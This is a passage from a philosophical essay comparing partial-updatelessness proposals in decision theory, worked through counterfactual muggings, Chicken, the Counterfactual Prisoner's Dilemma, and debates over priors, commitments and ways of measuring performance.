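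The agents may still have reasons to reject the clause. Suppose the second agent can get a 50% share for certain or demand 80% and risk refusal, and each 1% is worth 1 unit to him. If refusal sets off the doomsday device and he loses 100 units, he should demand 80% only if the chance of acceptance is above 83%. If the clause replaces the device with a struggle worth 20 units to him on average, a chance above 50% is enough. The first agent may therefore reject the clause for fear that it will make the second agent demand more.

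The Center suggests that an agent should accept such a clause only from counterparts who would have made the same demands if she had not taken part. Existing proofs that agents would then choose to take part also rely on assumptions about their beliefs, particularly about how those who refuse will bargain. An agent can therefore recognise an improvement without using her prior, but the prior matters when she decides whether to adopt it.

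Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study three settings, including one in which players can credibly reveal how they would have played and make commitments that depend on it. They give efficient algorithms for some versions of deciding whether such an improvement exists, and prove that other versions are computationally hard.

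Safe Pareto improvements are closer to Demski's all-upside cases than to counterfactual mugging. They can't replace a commitment to pay in the mugging, because paying leaves the agent $100 worse off after heads. The agent also can't always put off making them. One kind gives her successor a *surrogate goal*, something extra to care about, so that others will threaten that instead of what she really values. The Center thinks this may work only if she does it before making any other bargaining commitments.

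## How the proposals answer the same test problems

Three fair coins, A, B and C, have all landed heads, and for each one a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If that coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given her $1,000 if it had predicted that she would pay after heads. The agent saw coin A land before date *t*, but the predictor didn't know the result when it fixed its offer. Coin B also landed before *t*. The predictor knew that result when it fixed its offer, but the agent learned it only after *t*. Coin C landed after *t*, and the predictor had already fixed its offer by then. The predictor made all its predictions about her after *t*, and would have stood by each offer whichever way the coin fell.

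Before the tosses, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 per coin, or $1,350 for all three. A fully updateless agent therefore pays $300 for the three coins, while an updateful agent pays nothing.

If the agent is updateless from *t*, her prior includes the result of coin A but not of B or C. Paying is worth −$100 for A and $450 each for B and C, so she pays only for B and C. This holds whether she followed CDT or EDT before *t*. But if the predictor had examined her before *t*, an agent who followed CDT until then would not have paid for any of the coins.

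If she judges by the predictor's information, she conditions on coin B and ignores the other two results, so she pays for A and C. She and the dated agent both give up $200, and before the tosses both of their policies were worth $900, but they agree only about coin C. If she is updateless only about her location, she pays for none, because all three results are facts about the world. (This assumes that nobody with her evidence exists in a world where one of the coins landed tails.)

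The other proposals need more detail:

- Under the shared-knowledge rule, it matters what her counterparts know. The self who would have seen coin B land tails doesn't share the knowledge that it landed heads, whatever the predictor knew. The same is true of A and C, so she pays for all three.
- Under cohesive decision theory, she pays for all three if her initial credences leave the results open. On the literal reading of "initial", she would refuse for A if she had come into existence already knowing how it landed.
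- If she is open-minded, the answer depends on time 0. She pays for all three if time 0 came before she saw coin A, and for B and C if it was *t*. Awareness growth matters only if she thinks of something new about the coins.
- If she updates after a delay, she pays for the coins whose results she learned recently enough. She learned about A first, so she never pays for A while refusing for B or C.
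- If she updates only on calculations, she pays for all three, because she observed the results.
- If she relies on commitments, she pays for the coins she bound herself to pay for. At *t* she had a reason to include B and C but not A. She could even end up paying for A alone, if it was the only mugging she foresaw and she bound herself before seeing the coin.

### Six problems compared

The table applies the proposals to six problems discussed earlier, under these assumptions. The agent's starting point, whether a date, time 0 or a set of initial credences, comes before any toss or prediction. She works out the digit of pi after that point but shortly before the predictor asks for money, and nobody else has her evidence. Where CDT and EDT disagree, she uses EDT. In Chicken, she has just seen her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents dare no matter what.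 "Silent" means the proposal, as it stands, doesn't settle the case.

| Proposal | Transparent boxes, both full | Driver's chance of continuing | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit of pi | Same coin every week | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive decision theory | one box | 2/3 | pays | silent | always pays | silent |
| Updateless from a date | one box | 2/3 | pays | pays | always pays | dares |
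| Updateless only about location | both boxes | 2/3 | refuses | refuses | never pays | swerves |
| Predictor's information | one box | silent | pays | silent | always pays | silent |
| Shared knowledge | one box | 2/3 | pays | silent | always pays | silent |
| Open-minded | one box | 2/3 | pays | silent | always pays | swerves if *p* > 1/10 |
| Delayed updating | one box | 2/3 | pays | pays | pays, then stops | silent |
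| Updating only on calculations | one box | 2/3 | pays | refuses | always pays | silent |
| Separate commitments | one box if bound | 2/3 if bound | pays if bound | pays if bound | pays if bound | dares if bound |

The rule based on the predictor's information and the shared-knowledge rule have separate rows because they differ on the driver's problem, which has no predictor. In the Chicken column, *p* is the credence that the agent now thinks she should have given the unforeseen type at time 0.

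Several proposals give no definite answer about the digit of pi, for different reasons. Macé and colleagues explicitly leave open whether and how an agent should update on logical evidence. Meacham represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities over possibilities. If those possibilities are all mathematically consistent, the digit has the same parity in every one, and the agent refuses to pay. But then she must also have known all of mathematics from the start, and the theory doesn't cover an agent who didn't. The shared-knowledge rule's answer depends on whether impossible agents count as counterparts, and the answer from the rule based on the predictor's information depends on what the predictor had worked out when it fixed its terms.

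In Chicken, the agent who is updateless only about location has the easiest decision. She updates on the other driver having dared. Swerving is then better whatever type of driver she faces, so she needs no prior for the new type. The dated agent crashes because she keeps to the policy she ranked highest when she expected every opponent to give way.

Cohesive decision theory permits both daring and swerving in Chicken because Meacham's strategies assign acts to decision problems, which include the agent's current credences. At the start, this agent gave no credence to ever having an opinion about drivers who always dare, so a strategy of daring after forming such an opinion has the same cohesive expected utility as a strategy of swerving. Ur-priors could break the tie if they already covered such drivers.

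Delayed updating doesn't help when an agent thinks of a new type of driver, because conditioning a prior never adds a possibility to it, no matter how late the agent does it. The rule about calculations doesn't cover this case, because thinking of a new type isn't an observation or, in any obvious sense, a calculation.

The weekly mugging distinguishes delayed updating from the other proposals, but the answer for an agent who judges by the predictor's information depends on when the predictor sets its terms. The table's entry is for a predictor that set them once, before the toss. If the predictor sets new terms every week, it knows the result by the second week, so the agent pays once and then refuses.

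Demski also describes a weekly mugging that uses a digit of pi in *in defense of open minded udt*, for readers who would happily keep paying if it used a coin. An agent who updates only on calculations pays each week until she computes the digit. In the comments, one reader suggested that an agent might stop on the day she would have learned the digit if the predictor had never appeared. How long she paid would then depend on how hard the digit is to compute. Another reader would pay every time if the mugging used a coin but leaned towards never paying if it used a digit, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with everything else.

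### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

In Leong's Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which another forum writer devised independently, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100 whichever way a coin lands. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the other result. The agent's four possible policies have the following outcomes.

| Policy | Outcome if heads | Outcome if tails |
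|---|---|---|
| pay after both results | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| refuse after both | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, paying costs the agent $100, and she gets the $10,000 only if she would have paid after tails. The reverse holds if it lands tails, so her two possible selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both pay, she nets $9,900 however the coin falls.

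Suppose the coin lands heads and she conditions on that before ranking policies. The best policy is then to pay only after tails, which is worth $10,000, so she refuses to pay. If the coin had landed tails, she would have preferred to pay only after heads, and would have refused then too. The predictor foresees both refusals, so she gets nothing either way. This happens to an agent who is updateless only about her location, because she always conditions on the coin.

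Most of the other proposals produce the same loss only in certain circumstances. The dated agent gets nothing in either case if she learned the result before her date, as with coin A. An agent who judges by the predictor's information gets nothing if the predictor already knew the result when it set its terms, as with coin B. A delayed updater loses if the predictor asks after the delay ends, and an agent who relies on commitments loses if she hasn't made one. An agent who follows cohesive decision theory avoids the loss as long as her initial credences leave the result open.

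An agent who updates only on calculations pays when the predictor uses a coin. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* describes a version that uses a digit of pi, in which the predictor considers how the agent would respond if it were told the digit had the other parity. In this version, an agent who always pays nets $9,900 whatever the digit is.

The outcome for an agent who has computed the digit depends on what the predictor changes. If it also alters her calculation, so that her simulated self believes the digit is odd, that self refuses and she gets nothing. If it changes only the input, her simulated self still knows the digit is even. That self pays, because a policy of paying when told "odd" costs the real agent nothing. The real agent refuses and collects $10,000, which is $100 more than someone who always pays would get.

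A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* points out that a follower of EDT can update on everything and still avoid the loss if she believes her choices after heads and tails are sufficiently correlated. If *c* is how much paying now raises the probability that she would have paid after the other result, paying is worth $10,000 × *c* − $100, which is positive when *c* is more than one percentage point.

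This works for an agent who evaluates single acts, but not for one who ranks whole policies after conditioning on the coin, because each policy already specifies what she would do after the other result. Under EDT, choosing an act and choosing a policy usually lead to the same behaviour once the agent has all the evidence, but here they don't. Leong suggested weakening the correlation by charging $200 after tails instead of $100. At that price, paying after tails is worthwhile if the correlation is just two percentage points, so the change would have to weaken the correlation a great deal to matter.

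Losing here seems a more serious fault than refusing to pay in an ordinary mugging. Whether paying the mugger is a good policy depends on the agent's prior for tails, whereas paying in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma gets her $9,900 even if the coin is almost certain to land heads. Meacham's account of the "why ain'cha rich" argument doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is based on what an agent can expect before the toss, when she expects payers to end up richer in both. After seeing heads, she no longer expects payers to be richer in an ordinary mugging, but in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma she still expects them to be $9,900 richer when she refuses.

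A causal decision theorist can defend refusing in the same way she defends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whatever her other self would have done, refusing leaves her $100 better off than paying. Someone who accepts this argument for taking two boxes has little reason to reject it here.

The dilemma also gives less support to paying ordinary muggers than Leong hoped. The commenter expects that someone who pays here but not in an ordinary mugging will say that paying here is guaranteed to be better even in her own branch. She can therefore pay without caring what happens in the other branch.

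### Which cases separate the proposals

The ordinary counterfactual mugging with a coin is the standard test of updatelessness, but it does little to distinguish the partial theories, because seven of the nine proposals in the first table recommend paying without qualification. The proposals differ more in cases that separate two kinds of information that usually go together, such as when the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't, or works out a fact instead of seeing it.

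Cohesive decision theory and the shared-knowledge rule give the same answers to all six problems. They can disagree if the agent was equally likely to meet the mugger or the anti-mugger, who rewards people for refusing the mugger. She then refuses the mugger under cohesive decision theory, but she may pay him under the shared-knowledge rule, depending on who counts as her counterpart.

The proposals agree most on the absent-minded driver. Every proposal that covers this problem can have the driver continue with probability 2/3, including the one that updates on all facts about the world. That proposal differs from most of the others on the transparent boxes and the ordinary mugging, but both of those problems involve an unusual predictor. It also differs from most of the others on a card game with an ordinary opponent, described in the discussion of *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's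 Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*.

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows her policy, then states his honest probability that the card is high. Suppose Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows her low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time.

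When Alice holds a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents. If she is updateless only about her location, she shows it and loses more on average. If she is updateless from a date before the draw, she keeps it hidden, as a good poker player would. The commenter adds that a pseudorandom generator could choose the card, which would turn the game into a mugging with a logical coin. If Alice updates on calculations, she would still hide a low card she had only looked at, but she would show it if she had calculated the generator's output herself.

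At any given time, every proposal either includes a fact in the standpoint of evaluation or leaves it out. A forum commenter has sketched an alternative in which the agent gives some weight to branches she has ruled out, but less the longer ago they split from her own. Suppose this weight starts at 1 in the week of the toss and halves every week. In Demski's weekly mugging, where the prize is 100 times the payment, she pays as long as the weight is above 1/100, so she pays seven times and then stops. If the prize were $1,000, she would stop after four payments, whereas under a fixed delay she would make the same number of payments for either prize.

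## Whether partial updatelessness is principled or ad hoc

Most of the proposals recommend paying when the mugger uses a coin, but that verdict is easy to get. An agent who updated on everything except coins tossed by muggers would also pay, though the only reason to adopt her rule is that it produces this verdict.

A principled line between the information an agent updates on and the information she does not would meet four conditions. First, one can state it without listing the verdicts it is supposed to give. Second, it follows from an aim that someone could have before seeing those verdicts. Third, it gives definite answers. Fourth, an agent who used it to choose a decision theory would choose the one she already has.

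All nine proposals meet the first condition, so the table compares them on the other three. Its last column assumes that the agent trusts her present beliefs and that predictors care only about what she does.

| Proposal | Aim | What it leaves open | Would she keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive decision theory | do what she would have bound herself to do | which credences are "initial" | yes, by design |
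| Updateless from a date | be what she would have made herself at that date | little, once she has a date | yes |
| Updateless only about location | avoid counting the same waking twice | who counts as having her evidence | no |
| Predictor's information | use whatever the predictor takes as given | whose information, with several predictors or none | no |
| Shared knowledge | coordinate with her counterparts | who counts as a counterpart | only if everyone affected counts |
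| Open-minded | repair a prior that left something out | the credence for the new possibility | unclear |
| Delayed updating | repair a bad prior through experience | the length of the delay | no |
| Updating only on calculations | never have to choose as if she hadn't worked something out | what counts as part of her | no |
| Separate commitments | rely on her beliefs only where she has thought things through | little, if she remembers her commitments | only if she distrusts her beliefs about unforeseen cases |

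The dated theory does best here, but its aim makes sense only for an agent who rewrote herself on that date. Any other agent who adopts it has to explain why that date matters.

### Paying to be replaced

Every "no" in the last column follows from the same argument. Like the agent who updates after ten weeks, anyone who foresees that she will update on a coin tomorrow and then refuse the mugger would pay up to $450 today to commit herself to paying him. A mugger can create the same problem with any fact that the agent will later update on, such as a digit she is about to compute.

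The commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* who called studying such theories a waste of time held that "full updatelessness is forced by reflective consistency". That seems too strong, because the argument counts only against a standpoint that will keep changing. An agent who froze her beliefs this morning has no reason to set aside what she already knew then, just as Beth had no reason to move her date back. She is as reflectively consistent as someone who judges by ur-priors.

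It does show that a changing standpoint can cost money. If she spends $50 to bind herself to paying, she ends up with −$150 after heads and $950 after tails. If she were already someone who pays, she would end up with −$100 or $1,000, which is $50 better either way.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, mention a way to resist even this. On the time-slice view, tomorrow's agent is a different decision-maker from today's and has no duty to spare it a loss. The $50 is then like the cost of a contract between two people with different interests.

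Kollin raised a related objection with Soto, who had called CDT and EDT unstable because their followers want commitments. In the academic literature, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if she makes a plan and later departs from it. A sophisticated chooser never does this, because she foresees that she will refuse the mugger and so never plans to pay. Wei Dai answered that she still doesn't endorse her own theory, since before the toss she would rewrite herself if she could. Soto explained that he called a theory stable if its followers never need commitments. Kollin thought this sounded question-begging, and asked whether instability in that sense is a fault at all.

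An example from Carlsmith supports Kollin. If a powerful being pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, it may be rational to make yourself believe it, but the belief would still be false. Wanting to become a certain kind of agent is therefore weak evidence that such agents are right. Carlsmith suggests that the argument might survive if one counted only changes that help across many situations, or only fair problems. The ordinary mugging is fair by Demski's test, so a defender of updatelessness can take up that suggestion, but she then has to defend the test too.

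The $450 figure is also only as reliable as the credences used to calculate it. Demski worries that a broad prior might lead even a fully updateless agent to rewrite herself. A theorem by Demski and colleagues rules this out in fair problems, but it holds however bad her prior is. The possibility of a bad prior leads to the main complaint against full updatelessness.

### Someone has to choose the prior

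Demski points out in *in defense of open minded udt* that the mugging story doesn't contain the prior that theorists use to solve it. In the story, the coin has already landed. The theorist works backwards to a state of belief in which it might have landed either way, and gives that state to the agent. If probabilities are degrees of belief, the prior of ½ can't be justified by saying the coin is fair, because "50–50" describes someone's ignorance of how the coin lands rather than a property of the coin. If accuracy were the only standard, the best credence in heads would be 1, and nobody would ever pay. An updateless agent therefore needs some other standard for priors.

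Nobody has yet produced an objective prior, but Dai isn't sure that priors are merely subjective, and regards finding out what they should be as part of philosophy. One of the people who proposed open-minded updatelessness says in the comments on *in defense of open minded udt* that their original proposal would let an agent adopt an objective prior if reflection showed that there was one.

Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for anyone who says an agent should follow the policy she would have chosen from some earlier state of knowledge. He asks how far back she should go. Many people held religious beliefs as children that they now reject. Suppose an agent at age ten gave 30% credence to a god who punishes gamblers, and the punishment is as bad as losing $2,000. If being willing to pay muggers counts as gambling, then by her credences at ten it was worth $450 − 0.3 × $2,000 = −$150. She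 should refuse by those credences, but pay by the ones she held just before the toss.

Going back to an even earlier state of knowledge doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines a soul waiting to be born, and asks whether it knows any logic, or what credence it has that 2 + 2 = 5. The right state may also be one that nobody was ever in. For example, an agent who learned a digit of pi at school and first hears of the mugger's offer at forty already knew the digit when they learned of the offer.

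Even if the state of knowledge is settled, he doubts anyone could work out the best policy from it. The traveller in the desert might have resolved to pay the driver, or never to get into his car, so that her younger self would have been less inclined to wander into deserts.

Updateful agents need a prior too, but the choice of prior matters less for them. Suppose two agents start with credences of 10% and 90% in some hypothesis, then both see evidence that favours it by 1,000 to 1. If they update, their credences become 99.1% and 99.99%, and they will mostly act alike. If they are updateless, they also act alike in ordinary problems, where following the best policy amounts to updating. But in problems like the mugging, one keeps evaluating policies with a credence of 10% in the hypothesis and the other with 90%, whatever they see.

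So the charge of arbitrariness does apply to full updatelessness. This does little to defend the compromises, because most of them need both a prior and a line between the information an agent updates on and the information it doesn't.

### Learning against bargaining power

Soto thinks the trouble with drawing a line between information an agent updates on and information she doesn't comes from a trade-off that arises for every piece of information, rather than from carelessness. Learning helps an agent act well in situations she can't foresee, but if she lets her acts depend on what she has learned, she may lose the cooperation of her other possible selves or let an opponent steer her.

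I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility does not rule this out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the agent's acts don't affect how likely the various states of the world are. The mugging breaks this condition, since the agent's chance of receiving $1,000 depends on how she would respond to being asked for $100.

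One could turn the theorem into a rule that the agent updates wherever its conditions hold and sets information aside elsewhere. This is about as principled as a dividing line could be, but she has to find out where the conditions hold, and Soto argues that the same problem then arises for how she decides which information to use. If that decision procedure depends on all her information, others can already exploit it, and if it depends on none, she is being updateless.

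In Chicken, for example, Alice might resolve to swerve for a driver who can't help daring and to dare against one who is only trying to exploit her. An exploiter will then pretend to be the first kind of driver. If Alice ignores which kind a driver appears to be, she chooses her policy without the information she wanted to use.

A reader thought that software could avoid this. The reader argued that an agent can always do what she would have done in ignorance, so information should never hurt her. If she calculates that she would be better off not knowing something, she has found a situation she will handle badly, and she can patch her policy. Soto agreed that this may work for a particular prior. But he thought that to rule out such situations altogether, she would have to be completely updateless, and her choices would then depend on any errors in her prior.

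He and Demski had hoped to do better by using logical inductors to build learning about mathematics into the theory from the start. The trade-off remained, and so did the choice of what exactly to update on, which Soto calls a free parameter. In policy selection, one form of this parameter is the length of the delay. Diffractor has more hopeful results, but they assume that not too much information is harmful to learn. Soto thinks agents may still notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe.

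Demski thinks that the agent can get part of both benefits, for example by paying for a while in the weekly mugging and then stopping. Soto replied that the agent still faces the same choice each week, and that paying in some weeks and refusing in others doesn't remove it. Both are right, since a compromise can be worth having even if the conflict remains, but Demski's point matters more for someone who has to act.

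The same is possible in a single game if the agent randomizes her choice. A reader suggested that if Alice sees her opponent dare in Chicken, she should dare back just often enough to make him regret it. With the earlier payoffs, he loses 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash, so a crash risk slightly above 10% is enough. If he dares anyway, Alice's expected loss is about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, compared with 1 if she always swerved. She responds to his move, but not in the way that would then be best for her. Soto asked why she should take the risk once she knows that he has dared, and what would stop him from committing to punish players who do this.

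### Yudkowsky's reply

Soto describes agents that are afraid to learn, but Yudkowsky didn't recognise this as updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless someone would punish it specifically for having learned something, and that anyone who did this must lose by it.

Soto accepted this, and said that his talk of fear had been a simplification. The trade-off he describes is between letting an act depend on a fact and not letting it. An updateless agent uses her prior to choose between these, and different priors lead to different choices. Suppose two updateless drivers each think it 95% likely that the other will give way to someone who always dares. With the earlier payoffs, always daring is then the better policy, so they both dare and lose 10, even though each has reasoned correctly from her own prior.

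Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to be clever enough to avoid such outcomes. Soto answered that some tasks get harder as the players improve. A stronger Go player finds it no easier to beat a copy of herself, and bargaining may be similar, since cleverer agents also find better ways to get a larger share. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

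Yudkowsky's reply doesn't help anyone decide which facts should guide which acts. It leaves that decision to the prior.

### Measuring performance

Nobody would need a principle for choosing between decision theories if one theory plainly did better than the rest. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that "doing better" offers little guidance, and they go through several things it might mean.

Being principled might mean never acting in a way that is certain to turn out worse than some alternative. This standard counts against paying $50 to be bound, and against refusing after both results in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. It doesn't settle the ordinary mugging, where a payer either loses $100 or gains $1,000 and a refuser gets nothing, so neither is certain to do worse.

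It might mean doing well in the long run. An agent who pays in one mugging after another, each with a new coin, almost certainly comes out ahead. But Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that such results assume the decision can be repeated indefinitely, and some decisions can't be repeated.

A good past record isn't neutral either. Suppose 100 people were willing to pay muggers, and half of their coins landed heads and half tails. They gained $450 on average, yet all 50 who were asked for money lost $100. Someone being asked now has to decide whether to consider the results of all 100 people or only of the 50 who were asked. As Clifton and DiGiovanni say, a record is useful only to someone who already has a view about which past cases resemble the present one.

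That leaves intuitions about particular cases, which Meacham relies on. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that anyone who judges acts by their consequences can't also judge them by whether they seem intuitively right. They conclude that people need principles they accept for other reasons, the way many accept Occam's razor. One participant in the discussion of *Winning isn't enough* put the difficulty more sharply, saying that a precise definition of winning already contains a decision theory.

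Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes an objective way to compare decision theories. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and compares the average utility that results from each. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, the result depends on how much imposing a theory changes the prediction. EDT does better than CDT if imposing it raises the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing by more than a tenth of a percentage point ($1,000/$1,000,000). CDT does better if the predictor relies only on traits the policy doesn't change, such as age and education.

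The same measure applies to the mugging. A theory that recommends paying costs each person ½ × $100 = $50 on average. If imposing it raises the chance that the predictor expects payment by *r*, it also earns each person ½ × *r* × $1,000, so it is worth imposing if *r* is above 10%. But this average includes people whose coins fell tails. If the policy-maker can reach only people whom the mugger has already asked for money, the theory costs each of them $100 and earns them nothing. Choosing which population to average over is much the same as choosing a standpoint, so an agent can't use the measure to decide which standpoint to take.

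*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* raises a different kind of problem. In a population of many updateless agents and a few followers of CDT, randomly drawn pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing which theory their partner follows. Suppose 90% are updateless, mutual cooperation pays $2 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. The updateless agents do best as a group by cooperating, which earns them 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 on average. The followers of CDT defect and earn 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80 on average.

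Everyone would get $2 if all were updateless, but only $1 if all followed CDT. Sjölander's policy-maker would therefore impose updatelessness, even though CDT followers are richer in the mixed population. Sjölander leaves interactions between agents for later work. Dai lists the case among the open problems that make him doubt whether updateless decision theory is on the right track.

Soto considers survival as a test. An updateless agent bets heavily on her prior, like a gambler who maximises her expected wealth and is soon ruined, whereas an updateful agent can always avoid that ruin. But updateful agents may lose most of their resources to those who exploit them, and he doesn't know which effect is larger.

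### Updating on everything

Someone who finds all the lines arbitrary can decline to draw one. Daniel Herrmann, who discussed these questions with Soto, recommends dropping talk of counterfactuals and being completely updateful. This position is easy to state, usually gives definite answers, and has an obvious aim, which is to use the best information available. It also satisfies MacAskill's principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. It fails only the last of the four conditions, since an updateful agent would pay to bind its future choices.

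Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but not decisive, and he thinks it is in tension with one-boxing. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's great-grandfather made the prediction and left the boxes in the attic. Suppose an agent who follows EDT carries the opaque box downstairs, opens it and finds the million. If she updates on what she has seen, she goes back upstairs for the $1,000 in the other box, and a good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So EDT keeps its advantage in the ordinary problem only if she can't go back. An agent who follows CDT avoids the tension by taking both boxes from the start, but she also defects against an exact copy of herself, which Carlsmith considers crazy.

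He suspects that part of the dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker should commit to paying if she can, so he says the remaining question is whether to call the payment itself rational. That may be true of people who can commit in advance, but an agent who never had the chance still has to decide whether to hand over $100.

Another argument for updating starts from a forum commenter's observation that expected-utility maximisation is justified by consistency among many choices. A fully updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy, so that choice has nothing to be consistent with, and it is unclear why she should maximise expected utility. A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* drew the opposite lesson from the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from a few conditions on preferences among acts.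 Savage defines an act as any function from what the agent doesn't control to what she cares about, so a policy is an act.

The same reader noted that single turns in the absent-minded driver's problem violate one of Savage's conditions, because the value of continuing at one intersection depends on what the driver does at the other. This seems a fair answer to the commenter. The theorem is about how an agent ranks all the policies she might follow, and her ranking can be consistent even if she acts on it only once.

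An agent can also let her prior matter without letting it override what she now knows. This option came up in the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an agent's credence that Smith will win an election is anywhere from 30% to 70%. One bet pays her $12 if he wins and costs her $10 if he loses, and a later bet pays her $12 if he loses and costs her $10 if he wins. Each bet's expected value ranges from −$3.40 to $5.40 across her credences, so she may refuse either. Taking both guarantees her a $2 gain, but an agent who remakes her plan at every step might refuse both.

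The suggested remedy has two steps. She first discards every option that is worse than some other by all of her present credences. From the remaining options, she then discards any plan that was worse in the same way from a fixed earlier standpoint. So if she has refused the first bet, she must take the second. This rule can be stated in a sentence and has the clear aim of avoiding needless losses over time. But it does not support paying the mugger. After heads, refusing is better by every credence she has, so she discards paying before she consults the earlier standpoint.
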